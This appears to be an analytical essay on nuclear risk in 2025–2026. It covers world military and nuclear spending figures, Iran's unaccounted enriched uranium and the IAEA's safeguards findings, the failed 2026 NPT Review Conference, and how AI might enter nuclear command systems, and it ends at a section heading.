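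SIPRI's *Global military spending rise continues as European and Asian expenditures surge* (2026) discourages the term "arms spending" because weapons usually account for only a minority of military spending. According to the UN report, personnel costs alone take about 38 per cent of military budgets in developed countries and NATO members, and more than two-thirds in many developing countries.

SIPRI works from open sources, which are poor for some of the largest spenders. About 79 per cent of Russia's national defence budget was secret in 2025, up from 73 per cent the year before. SIPRI's figures for Russia, China, Ukraine and Saudi Arabia are estimates and together make up about a quarter of the world total. Iran publishes a military budget but also pays for missiles and drones with oil revenue outside that budget, so SIPRI thinks the official figures almost certainly understate its spending.

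SIPRI's regional totals exclude the United Arab Emirates, Syria, Venezuela and several other countries for lack of data. They also exclude North Korea, whose nuclear arsenal grew faster than any other in 2025.

The total can also change depending on what counts as military spending. In June 2025 NATO's members agreed to raise spending to 5 per cent of GDP by 2035, including up to 1.5 percentage points for loosely defined "defence- and security-related" items. Italy reportedly tried to include a bridge to Sicily. NATO's estimate of Canada's spending in 2025 was $5 billion higher than SIPRI's, and NATO did not publish what the extra money covered.

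### Why spending rose by both 6 per cent and 3 per cent

The increase from $2,718 billion to $2,887 billion is 6.2 per cent, but SIPRI reports growth of 2.9 per cent. The 6.2 per cent figure is nominal and compares dollar amounts at each year's prices and exchange rates. The 2.9 per cent figure is in real terms, since SIPRI measured both years in constant 2024 dollars to remove the effect of inflation.

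Inflation matters because an army may spend 5 per cent more on fuel and get the same amount. Exchange rates matter because SIPRI converts every budget into dollars. If the euro rises against the dollar, Germany's budget grows in dollars even if it is unchanged in euros. The combined effect can be large. Europe's spending rose 25 per cent in nominal terms, from $693 billion in SIPRI's 2025 release to $864 billion in the 2026 one, but 14 per cent in real terms. These nominal comparisons are rough because SIPRI revises earlier years with each release. For example, it now puts real growth in 2024 at 9.7 per cent.

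Iran's military spending fell by 5.6 per cent in real terms. With inflation at 42 per cent, that still implies that the government spent about a third more in its own currency.

### Who spent more in 2025

| Region | Spending, 2025 ($ billion) | Real change from 2024 | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americas | 1,065 | −6.6% | 37% |
| Europe | 864 | +14% | 30% |
| Asia and Oceania | 681 | +8.1% | 24% |
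| Middle East | 218 (uncertain) | +0.1% | 7.6% |
| Africa | 58.2 | +8.5% | 2.0% |
| World | 2,887 | +2.9% | 100% |

World military spending rose only modestly because spending in the United States fell by 7.5 per cent, to $954 billion. Spending outside the United States grew by 9.2 per cent, with a rapid build-up almost everywhere. The United States had accounted for about 37 per cent of the world total in 2024, so its decline offset nearly half of the growth elsewhere.

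The fall in American spending was mostly in military aid to Ukraine, which SIPRI counts as spending by the donor. Congress approved $127 billion for Ukraine through the Pentagon's budget in the previous three years and nothing new in 2025. The Pentagon had paid out only $65.1 billion of that by the end of 2025, so the fall seems to reflect what Congress approved more than what the government paid out that year. Investment in the United States' own nuclear and conventional forces increased, so the fall does not mean that the country was disarming.

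The dip is unlikely to last. By April 2026 Congress had approved more than $1 trillion for 2026, and Trump had proposed a budget that could bring the total to $1.5 trillion in 2027. SIPRI's Xiao Liang told the German broadcaster DW that the war in the Middle East and tensions in Asia would probably make the slowdown short-lived.

Europe's increase came from the war in Ukraine and doubts about American protection. Germany spent 24 per cent more and Spain 50 per cent more. Ukraine's military spending reached 40 per cent of its GDP. In Asia, China's spending rose 7.4 per cent, its 31st annual increase in a row, while Japan's rose 9.7 per cent and Taiwan's 14 per cent.

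The record looks less dramatic as a share of the world economy. Military spending took 2.5 per cent of world GDP in 2025, the highest share since 2009 but below the cold war range of about 5 to 8 per cent given in the UN report. Its average share of government budgets fell from 7.0 to 6.9 per cent.

### How much goes on nuclear weapons

The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) is the only organisation that estimates every year what all nine nuclear-armed states spend on nuclear weapons. ICAN's *Premeditated* (2026) puts the total for 2025 at $118.8 billion, or about 4.1 per cent of SIPRI's figure for all military spending.

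| State | Nuclear spending, 2025 ($ billion) | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 69.2 | warhead budget plus the Pentagon's request for nuclear forces |
| China | 13.5 | 4% of military spending |
| United Kingdom | 12.6 | official nuclear budget, less conventionally armed submarines |
| Russia | 9.5 | estimate for 2021, raised by 6% a year |
| France | 7.7 | official budget for nuclear deterrence |
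| India | 2.8 | 46% of the defence research budget, doubled |
| Pakistan | 1.5 | 10% of military spending |
| Israel | 1.2 | 5% of military spending, adjusted for recent wars |
| North Korea | 0.7 | 6% of an assumed military budget |

Three-quarters of the total comes from the United States, Britain and France, which publish relevant budgets. The other estimates are much weaker. ICAN assumes that nuclear weapons take a fixed 4 per cent of China's military budget, so the 7 per cent rise it reports in China's nuclear spending reflects growth in that budget and is not evidence that China spent more on warheads or missiles. The North Korean estimate combines a share of national income from 2009 with a nuclear share from 2011. Alicia Sanders-Zakre, who designed ICAN's method, calls the findings "a best estimate" in Ploughshares' *Why What We Don't Know About Nuclear Weapons Spending Is a Problem*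 and blames government secrecy.

ICAN's growth figures are also slightly inconsistent. It says spending rose by $16.8 billion, or 19 per cent, but a $16.8 billion increase would be about 16.5 per cent. The $16.8 billion is the sum of the changes it lists for each country, while the 19 per cent matches a comparison with the $100.2 billion in the previous year's report, *Hidden Costs* (2025). Both figures show a large increase, most of which came from the United States.

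Even if ICAN had missed half of all nuclear spending, more than 90 per cent of the world's military spending would still go on other things. Nuclear spending and total military spending can also move in opposite directions. In the United States in 2025, nuclear spending rose by 22 per cent while total military spending fell, so the total would have been a misleading guide to nuclear policy.

According to the UN report, world military spending reached its lowest point since the cold war in 1998, at about $1.2 trillion in 2023 prices, and had more than doubled by 2024. The number of nuclear warheads was falling for most of that time.

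Even nuclear spending is a poor measure of nuclear danger. ICAN's estimates imply that the United States spends seven times as much as Russia, which has more usable warheads. Much of the difference must come from wages, prices and the timing of large projects. In 2025, for instance, the United States put $9.9 billion into a new class of missile submarine that will replace older boats.

For a conference on the NPT, though, nuclear spending would have been a better comparison than the one Guterres chose. By the estimates available in April, the nine nuclear-armed states spent almost half as much on nuclear weapons in 2024 as the wealthy donors gave in aid. On the 2025 figures, they spent about two-thirds as much.

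### Whether rearmament adds to nuclear danger

Guterres listed military spending among the signs of nuclear danger without explaining the connection. His 2025 report gives part of an argument, saying that military build-ups "frequently fuel arms races" and make miscalculation more likely. It cites research showing that neighbours in East and South-East Asia tend to raise their budgets together. It also says that AI and quantum computing put armed forces under pressure to modernise, which links spending to the last of his claims.

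A country that cannot match its rival's conventional forces may rely more on nuclear ones. Pakistan is the clearest case. It spent $11.9 billion on its military in 2025, against India's $92.1 billion. ICAN estimates that Pakistan devotes about 10 per cent of its military budget to nuclear weapons and India 3 per cent. A parliamentary report gives the Pakistani estimate some official support, putting the share at 9.8 per cent in 2016. If India keeps adding conventional forces, Pakistan will have more reason to depend on nuclear weapons. Both countries increased their military spending in 2025 after four days of fighting that May with aircraft, drones and missiles.

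The same reasoning also supports rearmament, at least by the weaker side. During the cold war, NATO threatened to use nuclear weapons first partly because it doubted that its conventional forces could stop a Soviet invasion. A country with enough tanks, ammunition and air defences has less reason to make such a threat or to want a bomb of its own. On this view, some of Europe's extra spending could reduce nuclear danger. South Korea, which has no nuclear weapons, is investing in conventional forces for missile defence, pre-emptive strikes and retaliation to deter North Korea.

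South Korea's programme also shows a weakness in this argument for rearmament. Missile defences and the threat of retaliation might deter an attack without a South Korean bomb. But if North Korea expects a pre-emptive strike to destroy its missiles at the start of a war, it has a reason to launch them early. What the money buys therefore matters more than the amount spent, and SIPRI's total includes soldiers' pensions as well as long-range missiles. Conventional rearmament also does not always replace nuclear rearmament. France, for example, is increasing both its defence budget and its nuclear arsenal.

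The UN report's broader evidence is weak on cause and effect. The report doubts that military spending works because global security has worsened despite record spending. But it also says wars and rivalries are the most consistent reason governments spend more, so worsening security would produce the same pattern even if the extra spending made each country safer. Guterres made a similar causal claim when he launched the report. He accepted that governments have "legitimate security responsibilities", but said that excessive military spending often undermines peace by fuelling arms races and deepening mistrust. He did not say how much spending would be excessive.

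## Whether the Non-Proliferation Treaty is eroding

Guterres also said that the NPT had been eroding "for too long" and that some governments were "openly mulling" whether to acquire nuclear weapons. Erosion could mean that countries are leaving the treaty, that members are breaking it, or that the nuclear-weapon states are not keeping their promise to disarm. It could also mean that the treaty is losing authority, so that governments still praise it but give it less weight in their decisions. Only North Korea has ever announced that it was leaving. The evidence on the other three kinds of erosion is more worrying, and much of it concerns Iran.

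### Iran's missing uranium

Iran has belonged to the treaty since 1970 and says its nuclear programme is entirely peaceful. IAEA inspectors have found traces of uranium at sites Iran never declared, and Western officials think the traces may come from a secret weapons programme that lasted until 2003. In June 2025 the agency's Board of Governors found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement with France, Germany and the United States, says the agency's concerns had by then gone unresolved for more than six years.

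On 12 June 2025 Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day, and the United States later joined the campaign. The twelve days of attacks destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the new plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

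The agency has also lost track of Iran's most sensitive uranium. Its last estimate was 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60 per cent, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). Enrichment raises the share of the isotope uranium-235, which is about 90 per cent in weapons-grade uranium. Going from 60 to 90 per cent is a short step because most of the other atoms have already been removed. Of every 1,000 atoms in natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. Reaching 60 per cent means removing about 988 of the other 993, and reaching 90 per cent means removing only about four more.

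If all of the stock is enriched to 60 per cent, it contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235. The IAEA's rule of thumb is 25 kilograms per bomb, so that is enough for ten, the number the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, gave in 2025. He added that this did not mean Iran had a weapon. Iran would still have to enrich the material further, turn it into metal and build a working device.

Inspectors normally use seals, cameras and repeated measurements to keep an unbroken record of nuclear material, which they call continuity of knowledge. Once that record is broken, returning to the site is not enough to restore it. If inspectors found 400 kilograms in a tunnel, they would still have to work out whether the rest was buried, destroyed or hidden elsewhere.

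Inspectors regained some access for a time. In September 2025 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections could resume, and by November inspectors had visited many of the undamaged facilities, IAEA (2025) reported. On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again and hit more nuclear sites. Between the Board's meetings in June and September 2026, Iran allowed no inspections. In the following quarter, inspectors visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026).

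The strikes reduced the danger from Iran's enrichment capacity, which is far smaller than it was in early June 2025, but increased the danger from the uranium it already had. Inspectors could measure that stock then, but eighteen months later nobody outside Iran could say with confidence where it was.

### Whether the war excuses Iran

Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, argues that his country is unable, rather than unwilling, to meet its obligations. In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, Najafi (2026) relies on two rules in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties that can release a country from an obligation when performing it becomes impossible or when circumstances change fundamentally. He points out that the agency withdrew its inspectors for safety reasons, and says it has never reported the diversion of "one gram" of Iranian material.

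The safety argument had some force when he made it. That week American forces destroyed five Iranian oil tankers and Iran struck American targets in Jordan. But the argument does not explain the breach that the Board found before the first bomb fell, over questions that had nothing to do with the war. Iran has also failed to send the agency updated reports on its nuclear material, which it could do without letting anyone into a damaged building. Iran may fear that its enemies would use such a report to choose where to bomb next. That is an understandable reason to withhold the information, but Iran could still report it.

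Najafi's claim that Iran has not suspended its obligations is also hard to reconcile with Iran's July 2025 law suspending cooperation with the agency. Although there is no proof that Iran diverted material, the standard safeguards agreement allows the Board to report a country if inspectors cannot verify that nothing has been diverted.

The Board put off reporting Iran to the Security Council four times after the June 2025 finding. On 9 September 2026 it voted 23 to 3 to do so, with Russia, China and Niger against and eight abstentions. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Council is unlikely to act because Russia and China can veto any new sanctions. At a Council meeting in October, Grossi asked Iran for immediate access (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). A month later, the bombed sites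 were still closed to inspectors.

Both governments say they want a settlement, but their terms are incompatible. President Masoud Pezeshkian said in September that Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement. In November Iran told the agency that it could not discuss monitoring while under threat of attack, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). The Western powers call this "stonewalling" and say that safeguards are a legal duty, not something to trade for concessions.

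The American and Israeli strikes damaged the treaty in a different way, because they might lead a government to conclude that a bomb offers better protection than inspections do. The United States, a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty, bombed sites that were under IAEA safeguards, while nobody has bombed North Korea, which left the treaty and tested nuclear weapons. The strikes are easier to challenge under the UN Charter's rules on the use of force than under the NPT, since Israel is not a party and no article of the treaty forbids an attack on a nuclear facility.

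That conclusion would be too simple, because most members accept full safeguards and face no such threat, and Iran had enriched uranium to a level for which the United States and its allies see no civilian purpose. North Korea also had thousands of artillery pieces within range of Seoul long before it had a bomb. Still, the comparison gives Iranians who favor building a weapon an argument they did not have in 2024.

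Countries broke the treaty well before this. The IAEA's Board had already found Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Syria and, in 2005, Iran in breach of their safeguards agreements. But inspectors have never before gone so long without being able to account for so much material so close to weapons grade.

### Threats to leave

Members of Iran's parliament have repeatedly proposed leaving the NPT. Malek Shariati introduced a bill on 28 March 2026, a month into the war, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran Threatens to Withdraw from the NPT* (2026). Another member filed an urgent proposal in September, arguing that membership only harmed Iran. On 23 November, Azizi, the head of a parliamentary committee, said that several withdrawal bills were ready and awaiting a decision by the authorities, according to RIA Novosti (2026).

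That decision has not come. Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, a member of the parliament's national security committee, said in September that Iran would not withdraw, on the instructions of more senior officials. Vetogate (2026) reported his view that Iran should leave only once it has a nuclear weapon, since even debating withdrawal could bring extra costs. That view treats membership as useful cover for now, which makes his statement that Iran would not withdraw less reassuring.

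Analysts interviewed for DW's *Will Iran withdraw from nuclear non-proliferation treaty?* (2026) think Iran gains more from threatening to leave the treaty than from leaving it. Formal notice would start a three-month period in which Israel and the United States could decide to attack again. It would also complicate Russia's work at Bushehr. By remaining a member while restricting inspections, Iran leaves other countries unsure of its intentions.

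Membership figures are therefore a poor measure of how well the treaty is working. If Iran stays in the treaty and its uranium stays hidden, the number of parties will be unchanged, but the treaty will not be serving its main purpose there. However, Iran's leaders evidently think that leaving would have serious consequences, which suggests that the treaty still influences their decisions to some extent.

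### Which governments are considering the bomb

Politicians and officials in several countries had publicly discussed nuclear options before Guterres spoke. Some wanted their country to have its own nuclear weapons, while others wanted to host an ally's weapons or come under its protection.

| Country | Who spoke | What they suggested | Kind of arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | members of parliament, 2026 | leaving the NPT | could open the way to a national weapon |
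| Saudi Arabia | Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, 2018 and 2023 | matching an Iranian bomb | national weapon, on that condition |
| South Korea | President Yoon Suk Yeol, January 2023 | building a bomb if North Korea's threat grew | national weapon, soon played down |
| Turkey | President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, 2019 | that a ban on Turkish nuclear missiles was unacceptable | national weapon, by implication |
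| Japan | an unnamed official in the prime minister's office, December 2025 | that Japan should have nuclear weapons | national weapon, contrary to government policy |
| Poland | Prime Minister Donald Tusk, March 2025 | seeking capabilities related to nuclear weapons | unclear |
| Poland | President Andrzej Duda, 2022 to 2025 | stationing American weapons in Poland | hosting |
| Germany | Friedrich Merz, 2025 | talks with France and Britain on nuclear protection | sharing or protection |

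Guterres was right that countries are talking openly about acquiring nuclear weapons. Leaders of Saudi Arabia, South Korea and Turkey have suggested that their countries might want a bomb. But these statements vary widely in seriousness. Mohammed bin Salman's threat to seek a bomb depends on Iran getting one first. In South Korea, Yoon's government reaffirmed its commitment to the NPT within months, in return for a larger role in American nuclear planning. The Japanese government responded to the official's remark by restating its policy of not having, making or hosting nuclear weapons. None of these governments has announced a weapons programme.

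The South Korean public is more supportive of nuclear weapons than its government is. Polls regularly find that around 70 per cent of people favour a national bomb, though support drops when pollsters mention likely consequences such as sanctions or the departure of American troops. This support makes it easier for a future president to adopt a plan to build one, but it is not evidence that such a plan exists.

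A country's ability to build nuclear weapons does not necessarily match its interest in having them. Japan has several tonnes of separated plutonium at home but also one of the strongest official traditions against nuclear weapons. South Korea has advanced reactors and missiles but no plant for enriching uranium or separating plutonium. Saudi Arabia has even less of what it would need. Iran is the only country in the table with both a large stock of highly enriched uranium and a parliament debating withdrawal. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) shows that parliament was still debating the issue in mid-November.

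### Nuclear weapons on allies' territory

The United States keeps roughly 100 nuclear bombs at air bases in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey. American troops guard them in peacetime. In a war, some of these allies could drop the bombs from their own aircraft if the American president authorised it. This arrangement, known as NATO nuclear sharing, is older than the NPT.

NATO's members say nuclear sharing complies with the treaty's ban on transferring nuclear weapons because the United States keeps control of the weapons unless there is a decision to go to war, at which point the treaty would no longer apply. American officials explained this reading to the Soviet government during the negotiations, and Moscow still signed. Critics, including many non-aligned states, object that allied pilots train in peacetime to do what the treaty forbids. They also question why a treaty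 about nuclear weapons should lapse when someone might use them.

Neither side can win this argument from the treaty's text alone, which contains no exception for war. Nuclear sharing has existed for as long as the treaty has, so it is hard to present as a sign of recent erosion, and new sharing arrangements are better evidence.

In March 2023 Putin announced that Russia would station short-range nuclear weapons in Belarus, which had dropped its constitutional commitment to be nuclear-free the year before. He said that Russia would keep control of the weapons and that the United States had done the same for decades, although Russia had spent years calling NATO's practice a violation of the NPT. Belarusian crews have trained to use the weapons, but it is still unclear whether any warheads are there. Belarus gave up the Soviet weapons on its territory in the 1990s, so agreeing to host Russian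 ones is a real reversal, though it has not acquired weapons of its own.

France's plan for "forward deterrence", which Macron set out in March 2026, stays further from the treaty's limits. European allies could join French nuclear exercises and temporarily host nuclear-capable French aircraft. French crews would fly the aircraft, and only the French president could order the use of nuclear weapons. No ally would receive a weapon or control over one. But the plan involves more countries in nuclear operations, which increases the role of nuclear weapons in European defence when the treaty's members are supposed to be reducing it.

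Some argue that such arrangements help prevent proliferation. American protection was one reason West Germany did not build its own bomb. If Poland or Germany feels safe under a French or American guarantee, it has less reason to want its own weapon. But a guarantee has this effect only while the ally believes it. The arrangements also signal to countries without a nuclear ally that nuclear weapons are valuable, which is the opposite of what NPT members are supposed to accept.

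### The promise to disarm

The United States has said that the NPT is not a "nuclear disarmament treaty". This is partly right, since most of the treaty's articles deal with preventing the spread of weapons and with peaceful nuclear energy. But Article VI, which covers disarmament, is as binding as the rest, and the dispute is over what it requires.

On the narrow reading of Article VI, governments need only negotiate. In a 1996 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice held unanimously that they must also "bring to a conclusion" talks leading to nuclear disarmament in all its aspects. Advisory opinions are not binding, and the words "bring to a conclusion" do not appear in Article VI. Supporters of the court's reading reply that a duty to negotiate forever without agreeing on anything would be worthless.

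The five nuclear-weapon states have a weak record on either reading. The United States and Russia negotiated large cuts after the cold war, but those talks have ended and all five countries are modernising their forces. It is much easier to argue that the five together are not doing what they promised than to show that any one of them is acting in bad faith, because the United States, Russia and China can each point to a proposal of their own.

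Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters after the Review Conference that non-proliferation and disarmament were "two sides of the same coin". She said it was wrong for the nuclear-weapon states to assume that other states would keep their non-proliferation commitments regardless of progress on disarmament.

Nakamitsu's point is doubtful as a prediction about who will build a bomb. While the world's arsenals shrank by four-fifths after 1986, India and Pakistan openly became nuclear powers and North Korea tested its first weapon. Countries seem to seek the bomb mainly because of enemies nearby, not because Washington or Moscow has failed to disarm. Her point is stronger about other kinds of support for the treaty, because a state that feels cheated can stay non-nuclear and still refuse to help tighten the rules. Brazil, for example, has declined to accept the IAEA's additional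 protocol partly because the nuclear-weapon states have made too little progress on disarmament.

In July 2017, after many governments had lost patience with progress on disarmament under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which came into force in January 2021. Its members may not build, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or let anyone station them on their territory. More than 70 countries have joined, but no nuclear-armed state or NATO member has.

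Opponents say the prohibition treaty divides the NPT's members and pressures only democracies, whose publics can be persuaded. Supporters see it as a way to carry out Article VI. It has not drawn countries out of the NPT, since they can belong to both. But its members wrote it without the nuclear-weapon states, which is a sign of how little they expect from those states.

### How the 2026 conference collapsed

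The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, tried to avoid a last-minute failure by circulating a draft early. Over the next two weeks he revised it four times, cutting it from 13 pages to eight.

The largest cuts were to the section on disarmament. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists what was removed or weakened between the first version and the last, including criticism of countries that were expanding their arsenals, language on no first use, and a halt to the production of material for weapons. It also lists the principle that the treaty's indefinite extension in 1995 did not give the nuclear-weapon states a right to keep their weapons indefinitely. References to New START and to human control over nuclear weapons were removed as well.

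Viet issued the final version at midnight, as the last day began. According to Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, it left out several disputed subjects entirely instead of softening the wording. It omitted paragraphs on nuclear sharing and on North Korea, and an explicit mention of the IAEA's five safety principles for the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station in Ukraine, which Russian forces occupy. It kept a weaker form of a plan to make the nuclear-weapon states answer questions on their progress. They would have presented their reports in a "private plenary", probably without civil society present, and only in the next review cycle.

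One paragraph was still in brackets, the usual sign that delegates have not agreed on it. It expressed serious concern about unresolved breaches of safeguards agreements and ended by stressing that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Earlier drafts had contained much more on Iran's breaches and on the attacks on its nuclear facilities.

The sentence on Iran added little to the law. Article II already forbids Iran, like every other non-nuclear-weapon state, to make or acquire nuclear weapons. Only the word "never" went further, because a country that withdraws under Article X is no longer bound by the treaty. The sentence mattered more politically, because it singled out Iran in a document that no longer mentioned North Korea's weapons or the attacks on Iran.

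According to diplomats who spoke to Flatoff and Kimball, the United States insisted on keeping the wording about Iran. Iran refused to accept it and objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning the strikes. Late in the morning of 22 May, Viet told delegates that there was no consensus, and consultations continued into the afternoon. When the full conference met again around five o'clock, he announced that he would not submit the document for adoption.

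Viet could have presented the text anyway, which would have forced any country that opposed it to say so publicly. The rules also allowed a vote as a last resort. He said he did not press the matter because he wanted to stay neutral. He told reporters that "No one [state] blocked consensus", because he had seen that there was no consensus.

The United States then proposed saving the paragraphs on improving the review process as a separate decision. Japan supported this, but Russia and China opposed it. China's delegate said the conference could not pick out one part of a package. The parties agreed only on dates, with preparatory meetings from 2028 and the next Review Conference in 2031.

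### Who was responsible

The American delegate blamed Iran for holding the other members "hostage" and said that the United States had been ready to accept the final draft. Iran's delegate replied that two countries with nuclear weapons had attacked his own and were misusing the conference to distort the facts. Both accounts are incomplete. The United States would have given up little by accepting the draft, because it contained the sentence that the Americans had demanded. Iran was asking the conference to overlook a breach that the IAEA's Board had established.

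The quarrel over Iran was the immediate cause of the failure, but a compromise on it might not have saved the document. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) calls the Iran conflict the primary cause but lists other disputes that could have had the same result. For example, South Korea objected to the deletion of references to North Korea's programme, and the argument over Zaporizhzhia remained unresolved.

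Chatham House also blames the five nuclear-weapon states for removing even mild requests for transparency. *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference* (Wan, 2026) warns that the focus on Iran hides the draft's shortcomings. The campaign group Reaching Critical Will was harsher, saying the text read as if "written by the nuclear-armed States" (quoted in InDepthNews, 2026).

There was no document on 22 May because of Iran and the United States, but few other countries fought for one because of the five nuclear-weapon states. Elbahtimy noticed "widespread indifference" among many of the treaty's traditional supporters, who were disappointed but not distressed. A stronger draft might have failed sooner, because the five would have objected to it, but they would have had to do so openly.

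A review conference can succeed even when relations between the major powers are bad. Chatham House notes that before the 1985 conference, nuclear arsenals were close to their peak and Israel had bombed a safeguarded reactor in Iraq. The United States and the Soviet Union still worked together to get an agreed document. In 2026, no two major powers made a comparable effort.

### Whether a missing document matters

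The treaty can function without a conference document. Its articles remain in force, IAEA inspections do not depend on the review process, and the treaty survived earlier failures to agree on a document in 1980, 1990 and 2005. The European Leadership Network's *The NPT after New York* (2026) supports Hartwell and Spilman's view that a document is too narrow a test, citing most members' genuine commitment.

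NTI's *Three Strikes* (2026) compares the review conferences to the annual UN climate summits, which often produce weak agreements but keep countries talking and reporting within a common framework. The comparison is helpful but imperfect, because climate summits meet every year and usually produce some agreed text, whereas the NPT's parties last agreed on a substantive review in 2010 and will hold their next review conference in 2031.

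Elbahtimy calls the argument that outcomes don't matter "self-soothing". He thinks a treaty's strength comes from its wording but also from its political authority and its members' willingness to invest in it. To him, the unprecedented run of three failures suggests that the parties no longer agree even on the treaty's basic purpose.

The causes of the three failures partly support him. The 2015 conference broke down over a proposed zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East, the 2022 one over Russia's occupation of Zaporizhzhia, and the 2026 one over Iran. All three were regional disputes, and only the last was mainly about whether a member was complying with the treaty. This suggests that the failures came less from disagreement over the NPT's purpose than from governments putting other disputes ahead of the treaty. Its authority may suffer about as much either way.

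How governments respond when a state breaks the rules is a better test of the treaty's authority. In February 2006, Russia and China voted with the majority on the IAEA's Board to report Iran to the Security Council, which later imposed sanctions. In September 2026 both voted against, and new sanctions are unlikely. Losing their support is more serious than lacking a conference document, because enforcing safeguards is central to the treaty's daily work.

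Russia's break with the West over Ukraine and the American attacks on Iran explain that change better than the failed conferences, which probably did not cause it. But Elbahtimy's argument does not require the conferences to be the cause. The rivalries that stop the parties from agreeing on a text now also stop them from responding together when a state breaches the treaty, so the failures in New York are not harmless just because the treaty's procedures still operate.

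## How artificial intelligence could compound the nuclear danger

In his April speech, Guterres did not explain how AI would compound the nuclear threat. He came closer on 29 September 2026, when he said that advances in technology were raising the odds of mistake and miscalculation just as the safeguards against such dangers were breaking down, according to Xinhua. Researchers have described the possible mechanisms in far more detail. Some also worry that a government might use nuclear weapons deliberately because it fears losing them.

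### What "compound" can mean

Artificial intelligence could compound the nuclear danger by adding new risks, making existing ones more likely, or weakening safeguards. An enemy can attack a warning system that learns from data by corrupting that data, a risk that older radars did not have. False alarms long predate AI, but it could make them more frequent or harder to recognise. Convincing fake messages generated by AI could also make the hotlines that leaders use to clear up misunderstandings less trustworthy.

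Guterres's phrase "new dangers" suggests dangers separate from the existing ones, whereas in September he described existing dangers becoming more likely. He also said that safeguards were failing, but he did not blame technology for that.

In a 2025 SIPRI paper on military AI, Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer asked whether AI adds risks, worsens old ones or changes the nature of nuclear escalation. They did not settle the question, but they distinguished three kinds of escalation. In deliberate escalation, a government intends to intensify the conflict. In inadvertent escalation, it crosses a line without realising how its rival will react. In accidental escalation, somebody acts on an error or without authority. The phrase "mistake and miscalculation" covers the accidental and inadvertent kinds, but not a deliberate first strike by a frightened government.

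### Where AI could enter nuclear command

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, networks, procedures and people that a state uses to detect an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons and transmit orders. *On the Precipice* (Hays 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, lists the five functions that the Pentagon assigned to the American system in 2022. The right-hand column of the table gives possible, rather than known, uses of AI in each function.

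| Function | What happens | What AI could do |
|---|---|---|
| Detection, warning and attack characterisation | Sensors pick up a launch and officers judge what it is | sort the data, classify the object, predict where it will land |
| Adaptive nuclear planning | Planners prepare and revise options | draft, compare and update the options |
| Presidential decision conference | The president consults advisers and decides | summarise intelligence, rank or recommend responses |
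| Receipt and execution of orders | Crews receive the president's order and carry it out | find a working route for the message through a damaged network |
| Management and direction of forces | Commanders keep track of weapons and units | predict faults, schedule repairs, monitor readiness |

American planners want this system to satisfy their "always/never" rule. Crews must always be able to use nuclear weapons exactly as ordered, and nobody must ever be able to use them without the president's authorisation. A launch the president ordered because of a false warning would satisfy both requirements. Much of the concern about AI involves this case, in which every procedure works but the information is wrong.

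AI can also affect nuclear decisions from outside NC3, because nuclear and conventional forces share equipment. American early-warning satellites watch for nuclear and non-nuclear attacks, and Russia's Iskander launchers can fire missiles with nuclear or conventional warheads. An attack on such equipment in a conventional war could look like the start of a nuclear one. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025) argues that experts have focused too narrowly on AI in NC3, and that this mixing of nuclear and conventional missions is "arguably more concerning".

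### What armed forces use AI for now

All nine nuclear-armed states are secretive about their command systems, but Kristensen and Korda think it is clear that AI and machine learning now help to develop and run many of these systems. They assume that the main uses are in support, such as predicting when equipment will need maintenance, training crews on simulators and routinely monitoring nuclear forces. They do not think AI has a main role in launch authority, targeting or advice during a crisis.

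The examples in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) mostly fit that assumption. The American ones include diagnostics for an aircrew communications terminal, B-52 bomber maintenance and the use of OpenAI's models at national laboratories. India appears to use AI in manufacturing nuclear-capable missiles. The Chinese examples are less reassuring because they include radars and early-warning platforms, where AI would help operators understand what is happening. Saalman relied heavily on technical journals, news reports and industry sources because China and India publish little about their nuclear command systems.

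American plans go beyond support. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate in March 2025 that AI would "enable and accelerate human decision-making", according to Hays. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* reports that Air Force and Space Force officials also want AI to help orders arrive quickly and securely. Salem reported in *STRATCOM* that Cotton's successor, Richard Correll, said the Pentagon was integrating AI and autonomous systems while it modernised nuclear command, control and communications. American officials say that people will still decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

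The Pentagon is also building a network to connect sensors and commanders across all the armed services, and it relies on AI to interpret the data. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that one of the five lines of effort in the Pentagon's plan is to integrate NC3 with this network. If that happens, an AI error in a conventional system could reach nuclear commanders even if the nuclear system itself contained no AI.

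### Why most alarms of a rare attack are false

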